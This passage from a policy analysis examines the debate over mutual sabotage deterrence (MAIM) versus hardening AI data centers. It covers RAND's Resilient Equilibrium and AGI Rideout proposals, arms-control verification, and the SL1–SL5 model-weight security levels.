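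How much a rival should fear hardening depends on how well sabotage would work. If the critics are right that sabotage could not stop a determined government, hardening removes a restraint that was already weak. Hardening matters much more if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that exposed sites are easy to wreck, but then owners also have good reason to protect their sites from other attackers.

### Would anyone know when to act?

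Mazarr and his RAND colleagues saw no obvious point in a rival's progress at which an attack would be justified. They expected each government to watch the other with near paranoia in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja propose a recursion as one such point, and argue that threats can work even when the threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. No one has defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. In Hendrycks and Khoja's view, if talks failed to make the limits clear, the first mild acts of sabotage would do so.

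MIRI doubts that a recursion is a usable threshold, because it might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years. But a government could approach the threshold in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI already plays such a large part in AI engineering that the process has arguably begun.

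MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections later. That depends on how much spies and satellites can detect, and Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks they would detect less than the proposal assumes. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. These activities are easier to monitor, but forbidding them would rule out much of the existing AI industry.

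Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that keeping sites exposed would reduce that danger.

### Would states carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. China would need great confidence that superintelligence was close and decisive before risking an attack. The United States could also deter such an attack. Its 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even hacking an American AI project might seem too dangerous.

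Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers already routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

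Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. Besides the 70% chance already mentioned that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, he gives a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plausible argument with three uncertain steps can be less likely than not to hold.

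### Has any government adopted the view?

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy. Mazarr finds that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to think in these terms so far, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In the United States, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists a national AI deterrence strategy as something still to be developed. The strategy would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against anyone who stole American model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure. It is therefore meant to deter the kind of attack that MAIM requires rivals to be able to carry out.

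Governments may be preparing sabotage in secret, which public documents would not show. But there is no public norm against fortifying AI sites, so a state that fortifies one today breaks no promise and has little warning that a rival might see it as a hostile act.

### Does hardening reveal intent?

Hardening could alarm a rival because it makes a dash easier to complete, or because it shows that the owner plans one. The first concern follows from the logic of MAIM, if sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja raise the second only for a state that hardens its AI project while refusing transparency and negotiation, after other states have already begun to escalate. Those other states would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Hardening is much weaker evidence of such intentions if a state does it before anyone has threatened it or asked for talks.

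How much a rival should infer from hardening depends on how often peaceful states harden too. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state plans a dash, and that 90% of states planning one would harden. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how likely the rival should think a dash is after seeing a bunker.

| Share of peaceful states that would harden | Chance of a dash, after seeing a bunker |
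|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 11% |

In the last row, a rival can learn almost nothing from the bunker. An agreement not to fortify would move states toward the first row, because it would give peaceful governments that signed it a reason to leave their sites exposed. It would therefore help create the signal that Hendrycks and Khoja want to read. Drone and missile attacks by third countries move states toward the last row, because they give peaceful governments a reason to fortify.

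Strategists already recommend hardening AI facilities for opposite purposes, and a rival looking at the hardened sites could not tell which advice a government had followed. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation, partly to keep open the option of a decisive victory. Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, thinks resilience makes war less likely, and wants the United States to harden and disperse its AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's.

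The claim that hardening a site reveals its owner's intent would be stronger if governments under no drone or missile threat from third parties buried their largest training sites and refused to discuss them. But if owners with no prospect of leading in AI, such as ordinary cloud companies near a war, fortified their data centers just as heavily, hardening would be weaker evidence of intent.

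## The view that well-protected AI sites make war less likely

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, all writing for RAND, want the United States to protect its AI sites so well that nobody could halt American AI development by attacking them. Mazarr calls his plan Resilient Equilibrium and offers it as an alternative to MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller call theirs AGI Rideout. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that does a broad range of important tasks as well as people or better. They want the country to get through the race to AGI without a strategic disaster and with as many options as possible left at the end, rather than to win the race or slow it.

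### How protection could remove the temptation to attack

Mueller had already developed much of the reasoning in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His main worry is preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop or slow a rival's AI program before the rival becomes too powerful. A government considering such an attack compares it with leaving the rival alone, and the rival can influence that choice by making an attack unlikely to work, threatening to punish it, or making peace more attractive.

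A simplified calculation shows how protection, threats and reassurance affect the decision to attack. Let p be the chance that an attack would stop the program, L what the attacker expects to lose if the program goes ahead, and C the losses from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C. Protection lowers p, threats raise C, and reassurance lowers L. The numbers below are invented.

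| Case | p | L | C | p × L | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed sites | 60% | 100 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| Protected sites | 10% | 100 | 30 | 10 | No |
| Protected sites, cheap deniable attack | 10% | 100 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Protected sites, rival fears total defeat | 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 100 | Yes |

The second row is the core of the case for protection. If an attack would probably fail, a rival that dislikes the program has no reason to start a war over it. Protection may also make the owner less likely to strike first. A government that expects to lose its AI program in the first hours of a crisis has a reason to attack the other side's missiles and hackers before that happens, whereas one whose program would survive can wait and find out what is going on.

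The last two rows are cases in which protection fails to deter an attack. Mueller warns that protection deters only if attackers would lose a lot by trying, since otherwise they may as well try. He also cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation.

The plan also has to get through the construction period, when supporters of MAIM fear an early attack. Work from RAND offers a partial answer for the United States. Mueller argues that the US AI industry is already so large and varied that it is hard to attack effectively, so further protection would not suddenly end a rival's chance to attack. A country with one or two big AI sites could not rely on this argument.

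### The measures and the pledges

Mazarr lists several ways to protect an AI system: hiding and dispersing its parts, actively defending it against physical and virtual attack, hardening it, and building in redundancy. Mueller explains what most of these do. Active defenses intercept an attack before it arrives, while concealment and decoys stop the attacker from aiming well. Hardening takes different forms for a data center facing a missile and an engineer facing bribery or assassination. Redundant capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries, lets work continue after a successful attack.

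These protections cost money up front, whether or not anyone would have attacked. Duplicate sites and tight security also slow research, and governments that expect the most from AGI will mind the delay most. Worse, an attacker can target whatever the owner left unprotected, so an incomplete defense may be worth little. Mueller expects private companies, which own most American AI sites, to resist these sacrifices unless someone convinces them they are necessary.

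Frelinger and Mueller describe AGI Rideout as relatively low-cost, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of their paper. The reviewer doubts this because the plan includes hardening, dispersal, protection for key staff, and two new government bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The review is a second-hand account, but the objection fits what Mueller wrote about costs in 2025.

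Both plans extend well beyond AI sites. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr wants much stronger cybersecurity, better protection of critical infrastructure, and a population trained to cope with disruption. Most of this threatens nobody, and Mueller points out that most measures that protect an AI industry add little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war. His point is probably the best argument these RAND researchers have against the claim that shielding AI sites is itself a threat.

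Mazarr pairs protection with restraint. He proposes that the United States make the promise not to attack China's AI programs official doctrine, and that China make the same promise in return. He thinks the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but he sees them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, to avoid seeming to want to subjugate anyone.

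A promise not to attack is a weak signal when it comes from the leading country. The leader has the least to gain from attacking its rival's program, so it would make the promise even if it were planning a breakout. The trailing country gives up much more, because it loses its means of stopping a breakout. Beijing could reasonably see a mutual pledge as favoring the United States unless Washington added a concession that a state planning a breakout would not want to make.

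### Missile silos and missile shields

Mazarr's historical model is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. In the 1950s, bombers and the first long-range missiles mostly stood in the open, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them, so each side had a reason to fire early in a crisis. In the 1960s, both superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos and sent others to sea in submarines. An attacker could no longer expect to escape retaliation, and a government that received an alarming radar report could wait before responding. Mazarr concedes that both sides tried to escape this situation, but thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack was futile.

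*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI as an instrument of national power, makes a similar comparison from the attacker's side. Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields, silos and the facilities that served them, and the paper treats attacks on data centers that train or run military AI as plausible. It also mentions attacks that physical protection would not stop, such as propaganda that turns local residents against a data center or the power and water projects it needs.

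The comparison with silos is flawed because a silo protects a weapon that would be used to retaliate, and an AI site contains no such weapon. If the United States lost every data center it had, its submarines could still destroy the attacker's cities. Mazarr wants to preserve the ability to retaliate with many tools, but most of those tools are military forces that don't depend on whether an AI site survives. Protecting AI sites preserves the ability to keep developing and running AI. The reviewer of AGI Rideout adds that an AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, may improve itself.

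Whether a protected AI site is more like a silo or a missile shield therefore depends on what the AI could do to a rival's nuclear forces. If the AI could disarm those forces or block whatever they launched, the site would be like a shield under construction. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this very unlikely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at nearly the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. Hacking would probably disable the defender's command systems only for a while, and the defender could air-gap them more strictly. Perfect missile defense would be harder still, since a state can smuggle warheads in or deliver them underwater.

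If Fearon is right, a protected AI site could make its owner richer and better armed, but could not put a nuclear-armed rival at the owner's mercy. A missile silo would then be the better comparison, at least between nuclear powers. A state without nuclear weapons would have more reason to worry.

However, governments also react to shields that don't work. Fearon thinks that Russian worries about American missile defenses contributed to the development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead past any such defense. Mueller says more generally that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. So a government that trusts its submarines could see a protected AI site as a silo, while one that doesn't could see the same site as a shield. Changes in a government's nuclear forces would be good evidence of which view it holds.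 If China or Russia began adding warheads or mobile launchers and gave American AI as the reason, Washington should assume that they see its protected sites as part of a shield.

### Does the advantage arrive gradually?

Mazarr's plan assumes that L in the calculation above is modest, because an AI lead builds up slowly. He expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, with no single moment that would let one country dominate the rest. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for greater intelligence to bring quick, proportionate gains, and that even where AI helps, people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, not a sprint.

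Jim Mitre, also at RAND, warned a Senate subcommittee of the opposite possibility, that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. This example is a problem for Mazarr's argument, because the delays it relies on come largely from laboratories and factories, which a cyberweapon doesn't need.

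The speed of AI research is also uncertain. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, rapid progress toward automated AI research is well supported, but it is unclear how much this will accelerate AI capabilities. The reviewer of *AGI Rideout* thinks Frelinger and Mueller underrate the possibility of very fast self-improvement, since a country that "rides out" such a period might emerge intact but hopelessly behind.

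Mazarr's argument depends on both smooth progress and a small gap between the leaders, because a country that improves steadily but a little faster each month can still end up far ahead. Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Comparing the best American and Chinese models over the next few years would test that assumption. If the gap stays at a few months, Mazarr's premise looks much safer, but if it widens as AI does more of the research, a rival has good reason to fear a protected site.

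Leaders may act on a fear of sudden defeat even if progress is gradual. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser. The more advantage participants expected a country to gain by being first, the more seriously they took destabilizing options. Mazarr's impression that neither government thinks this way dates from early 2026. By September, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) had reported on *Superpowers and AGI*, written by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes argues that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the United States should consider military strikes on its data centers, including preventive ones. A think tank's advice isn't government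 policy, but a Chinese official who read it would have a new reason to harden those data centers.

The premise also affects how much good protection can do. If leaders expect slow, uneven progress, they have little reason to attack even an exposed site. If they expect total defeat, good protection may not deter them, as in the last row of the table of invented numbers. Protection therefore does most to prevent war when rivals are worried but do not expect total defeat.

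### Racers want the same protection

Delaney drew up separate lists of policies for people who prefer MAIM and people who prefer that the United States race ahead. Mazarr's recommendations overlap heavily with the second list.

| Policy | People who prefer MAIM | People who prefer a US race | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Keep sites easy to sabotage | Harden data centers early | Harden |
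| Location | Build in remote places | Spread training over several sites | Disperse and hide |
| Cybersecurity | Stop short of the highest level | Not listed | Raise it sharply |
| Retaliation for attacks on AI | Not listed | Commit to severe retaliation | Keep the means to retaliate |
| Message to China | A race to superintelligence is dangerous | America does not plan to crush China | America will not attack Chinese AI |
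| Attacks on the rival's AI | Draw up plans for them | Not listed | Renounce them |

Delaney favors stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see more and use hacking instead of missiles. He favors hardening early because AI development may have to move underground to continue under attack. So a rival that sees a very secure site can infer that the owner has probably not accepted MAIM, but not whether the owner wants a stable balance or a decisive lead.

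Delaney also wants racers to invest in confidence-building and credible commitments, so reassurances from Washington wouldn't settle the question either. The pace of development wouldn't settle it, because Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing heavily so as not to fall behind, and Frelinger and Mueller reject limits on progress. The reviewer of AGI Rideout objects that Beijing could interpret hardening as preparation for a breakout, and Delaney's lists show that this would be a reasonable reading.

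Protection can even contribute to a lead. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country slightly better at withstanding AI accidents could gain a decisive competitive edge over time. Some changes that look like preparation for attack may have other causes. According to *Against racing to AGI*, better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many places should eventually make huge data centers unnecessary for advancing AI. If the industry dispersed for that reason, it would become harder to sabotage even if no one had intended that.

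### Hiding and reassuring

Mazarr wants the United States to hide parts of its AI system and be transparent about its posture, while learning as much as possible about China's AI programs. If both countries followed this advice, each would try to find what the other was hiding. A rival that knows some computing capacity is hidden has to guess how much, and a government afraid of a breakout will probably guess high.

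Mueller acknowledges that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Sharing technology and developing it openly may make rivals less suspicious, but it also helps them attack. He also doubts that the United States could reassure rivals by leaving its AI industry exposed, since much of the industry is redundant and privately owned, and making it vulnerable enough would be difficult.

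During the Cold War, each superpower knew roughly how many submarines the other had, because satellites could count them as shipyards built them, but neither could reliably find them at sea. Gigawatt AI campuses don't allow the same combination of openness and secrecy. Their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, so hiding a campus would mean splitting it into smaller sites that look like ordinary data centers, which a rival could neither find nor count. Concealment damages reassurance more than any of Mazarr's other measures. His plan could also most easily do without it, because spare capacity, hardening and air defense work even when the rival knows about them.

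## The view that theft protection can be kept apart from hardening, and its critics

Supporters of MAIM and their critics at RAND disagree about protecting AI sites from rival states, but neither side wants terrorists to get hold of model weights. This suggests a compromise in which owners would keep out terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but a rival state could still watch the project and, in some versions, sabotage it.

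### Three versions of the compromise

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China can deter each other, but neither can reliably deter a terrorist group, so both have to keep the best chips and models out of terrorists' reach. On this view, rivals should want each other to succeed. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post introducing the paper, Hendrycks points out that the United States benefits when Russia knows where its own nuclear material is, and argues that the same holds for advanced chips.

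In the post, Hendrycks considers security against insiders and non-state attackers much more important than security that could defeat a superpower. On RAND's scale for protecting model weights, which runs from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states), he puts SL3 or SL4 above SL5. Part of his reason is that SL5 could exclude many researchers at American labs, since many have family in rival countries and many would fail a security clearance.

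*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, presents the compromise as necessary for MAIM to be stable. It leaves open what level of security would be right and how an owner could expose a project to sabotage only "by the right actors". It also argues that the balance probably would not last, because each side would keep strengthening its defenses while the other used up its methods of sabotage.

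Delaney recommends stopping short of SL5 only to people who prefer MAIM to an American race. That preference depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long slowdown, and how much they mind sharing the future with China. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree widely on all three.

For now, even the compromise would require most labs to tighten their security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post, says AI companies are far from state-proof security and predicts that reaching it would slow research considerably. Unlike Hendrycks, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational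 Awareness*, that labs must prepare for the full force of foreign espionage. But a lab following either of them would start with much the same improvements.

Labs still have to choose between SL4 and SL5 before they reach SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers the requirements that take years to meet, such as building facilities and buying hardware, and warns that owners who want SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029 have to start now. An owner who stops at SL4 could not catch up quickly if a rival turned hostile. By Jervis's reasoning about warning time, that delay should reassure the rival, but it is also a good reason for the owner not to stop at SL4.

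### Why a state might refuse

If a rival's spies can get into a site, they can steal from it. In principle, though, an owner could let them follow a training run's progress without letting them copy the model weights. A strict cap on outgoing data would do this, because progress reports are far smaller than the weights. The cap would not protect algorithms. It would also help little if the rival were meant to keep its ability to sabotage the project, since a hacker who can corrupt a training run may also be able to plant a backdoor.

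*AI Security Priorities* estimates that an adversary who stole a leading model's weights could erase years of the leading state's technological advantage. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards. If the thief is a state with less secure labs, terrorists could then steal the weights from those labs, an outcome everyone wants to prevent.

It is also hard to build defenses that stop a gang but not a government. Vetting that catches an engineer bribed by criminals, for example, will often catch one bribed by an intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect capable AI hackers to lower the barriers for rogue groups. If so, owners will need increasingly strong defenses just to keep out criminals, and those defenses will also block more of what states can do. The range of security levels that stop criminals but not states would then shrink and might disappear.

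Theft protection alone might alarm a rival. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month as the only owner of a powerful AI is worth 10 to a state. A 24-month lead is then worth 240, but only 30 if the rival steals the weights after three months, so securing the weights would make winning worth eight times as much. The post presents the added incentive to race as one possible effect of better security, not as an argument against it.

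Writers on both sides of the MAIM debate have suggested that the prospect of stealing models could make a country less likely to attack. Delaney notes that if China expected to keep stealing American models late into the race, it might never fall far behind and would have no need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, SL5 security could alarm Russia as much as a bunker would.

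Model theft would not reassure every country that is behind, because a country with too few chips could have the leader's models and still be unable to compete. Theft would also alarm the leader, and *AI Security Priorities* predicts that it would make the race worse. The net effect on the risk of war is unclear, but the compromise relies on theft protection being the harmless part of site security, and it is not harmless.

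An arms control agreement might also require more theft protection than the compromise allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how states could check what others do with finished models. Inspectors would have to monitor every computer running a model, which may be possible only if the weights never leave a few known data centers. The paper therefore calls for extremely strong weight security that the other party could verify, and warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. Governments that had deliberately stopped at SL4 would struggle to sign such an agreement.

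A commenter on Hendrycks's post objected that any state determined to be first would bury its computers and air-gap them. Outsiders could not then tell whether the computers were catching up with ChatGPT or doing research far beyond human ability. The compromise therefore works only if governments agree on limits and can check them.

### When states can agree to limit a technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states have agreed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but not others. They describe each technology by its distinguishability and integration.

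Jervis used "distinguishability" for the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. Vaynman and Volpe use it for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It is high if the military version looks different, comes from a different production process, is kept in different places, and takes a long time to make from the civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a net for clearing debris from orbit looks very much like a weapon for capturing satellites.

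Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses have high integration. Integration matters because inspectors who come to check one thing will also see others. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one who visits a commercial drone factory could learn trade secrets and which buildings to bomb in a war.

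An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the state being inspected. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and letting them see it is riskier for the state when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", where states reject nearly every possible agreement.

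| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian use look different** | Best prospects. Example: long-range ballistic missiles | Modest prospects. States watch from outside or restrict inspections. Examples: warships, military aircraft |
| **They look alike** | Modest prospects. States accept intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | Dead zone. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

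Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and found that no agreement had emerged for almost any technology in the dead zone. They acknowledge that politics also affects the outcome. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. This difficulty in separating civilian from military uses helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, though disputes over export controls and research on defenses against biological weapons also blocked one.

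### Where AI falls

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and a developer might convert it in hours. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. States accepted IAEA inspectors because nuclear facilities are largely separate from everything else. Inspectors checking an AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, which are among its owner's most valuable secrets.

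But protective measures apply to buildings, which are easier to observe than AI models. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies the framework to each stage of a model's development and finds military and civilian purposes hard to separate throughout. Computing power is the most promising place to try to separate them. Daley puts large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because observers can find them but one cluster may serve commercial, scientific, intelligence and military users.

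Governments can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1960s American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, while the space rockets still stood above ground. If states buried only the AI systems they meant for war, burial would similarly help rivals identify those systems. Hendrycks and colleagues would still object, because a rival that can recognize a buried site may be unable to stop what happens in it.

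Vaynman and Volpe's chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or develop them on air-gapped networks. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the cartel's rules to get advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets.

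Theft protection would undermine one of these markers. An air gap identifies military AI only if civilian developers don't use one, and a civilian lab that wanted to keep foreign hackers away from its weights would have good reason to install one. The more seriously civilian labs took theft, the weaker an air gap would be as evidence of military use. Special chips or watermarks would avoid this problem, since the risk of theft gives civilian labs no reason to adopt them.

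Vaynman and Volpe also say their cartel would work only if nobody could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating could not bring a large gain, and the first state to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions rule out the breakout that makes protected sites frightening, so the proposal suits the gradual competition Mazarr expects much better than the sudden one Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

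### Where protective measures fall

The framework can also help judge whether states could agree to limit particular protective measures. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate fences or bunkers, so the ratings in the table are the author's own. The table adapts distinguishability to mean how easily outsiders could tell ordinary security from preparation for a breakout, and bases integration on how much inspecting a measure would reveal about other things.

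| Measure | Could outsiders tell ordinary security from preparation for a breakout? | Would an inspection expose other secrets? | Prospects for an agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and vetting | No: both need the same people and checks | Yes: staff records and weak points | Dead zone |
| Access control | No | Yes: who works on what | Dead zone |
| Air gap | No: an owner can disconnect a network quickly and out of sight | Yes: inspectors would have to examine the network that holds the model | Dead zone |
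| On-site power | Rarely: the plant is visible, but many owners want one for commercial reasons | Somewhat: fuel and output records hint at computing activity | Modest |
| Burial | Often: digging is slow and visible, and owners in peaceful countries seldom need it | Little, if inspectors stay outside the computing halls | Best |
| Dispersal | No: cloud companies spread out anyway | Yes: the sites serve many customers | Dead zone |
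| Air defense | Partly: the batteries look military, but an owner may fear a third country | Yes: a country's wider air defenses | Modest |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of banning large data centers from being buried or put in submarines. Two governments could verify compliance with a ban on burial. They would have much more trouble confirming that an owner had not gone beyond SL4, because most of the additional protections are inside the network, where an inspector would be close to the weights. A ban on burial would also have little effect on theft protection, since earth does little to keep thieves out.

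A compromise that limits strike protection is therefore easier to put into practice than one that limits cybersecurity, but it leaves out sabotage. An owner could obey a ban on bunkers and still make its networks so secure that a rival could stop a dash only with missiles, which is the danger Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about.

Burial would move down the table toward the dead zone if drone and missile attacks gave cautious owners everywhere a reason to dig.

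### The main points of disagreement

The three positions rest on different answers to six questions:

- **Can an owner stop thieves without also stopping a rival state?** If guards, access controls and air gaps block both, the compromise fails, and governments have to choose between leaving sites exposed and protecting them fully.
- **Why do owners build their own power plants?** If the main reason is that grid connections take too long, a private plant says little about a breakout.
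- **How far do attacks by third countries explain burial, dispersal and air defense?** The more they explain, the less these measures reveal, and the more a ban would cost owners.
- **How much can outsiders see?** MAIM depends on the answer much more than the RAND researchers' plans do.
- **Can an owner prove what its protection is for?** Declarations and inspections could make protected sites less alarming, provided that they don't give away the secrets the owner is protecting.
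- **Would rivals accept a common standard for theft protection?** States that distrust each other have cooperated on guarding nuclear material, which they all want to keep from terrorists. AI weights differ because a rival state may want to steal them too.

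## Guards, access controls and air gaps

An owner could in principle stop thieves without also stopping sabotage by a rival state, largely because a thief has to get something out of an AI site while a saboteur has to get something in. But the security standards that governments and companies are now writing mix the two kinds of protection, and their strictest levels come close to sealing a site in both directions.

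### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) defined levels SL1 to SL5 in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system would probably stop and lists minimum measures for doing so. A site must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
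|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centers, weights kept only on servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Two |
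| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no personal devices near the weights | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

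RAND considered only theft of the weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or shut down a site, so a site could in principle meet RAND's SL5 and still be open to sabotage. But many of the measures protect against both theft and sabotage. At SL3 the owner frequently compares its systems with a trusted reference copy, which would expose a saboteur's changes as well as a thief's tools. SL3 also requires the owner to secure every supplier, including the maker of the air conditioners. An owner who moves to higher levels only to protect the weights therefore also becomes harder to sabotage at each level, with the largest gain at SL5, where the network is isolated.

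### Standards since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft by the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, aims to keep models and research uncorrupted and available as well as to prevent theft. "SL5" therefore has two meanings, and a government that declared its AI sites SL5 would have to say which one it meant.

The draft is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating AI research, the stage that supporters of MAIM most want rivals to be able to interrupt. It acknowledges that states will have strong reasons to acquire this capability or keep a rival from getting it. It aims to let a lab switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A rival could reasonably see that as a plan to seal the site just before a dash for the capability, although a lab that fears theft would want to seal it at the same moment.

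The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST, the federal standards agency, responded in July 2026 with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves fences, buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to related work. Compliance is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that earlier NIST guidelines became requirements for federal contractors.

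Many groups are writing rules, as the agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held the same month shows. Speakers presented a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's SL5 draft, a framework from NIST's own AI center, and a version of the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms adapted to AI data centers. No talk title mentioned SL4, the level at which some supporters of MAIM want labs to stop. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants defense and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and to test them in a government facility.

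IAPS argues that a standard would let companies credibly show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Rival governments' intelligence analysts would also read the certificates, but nobody seems to have designed these standards with them in mind.

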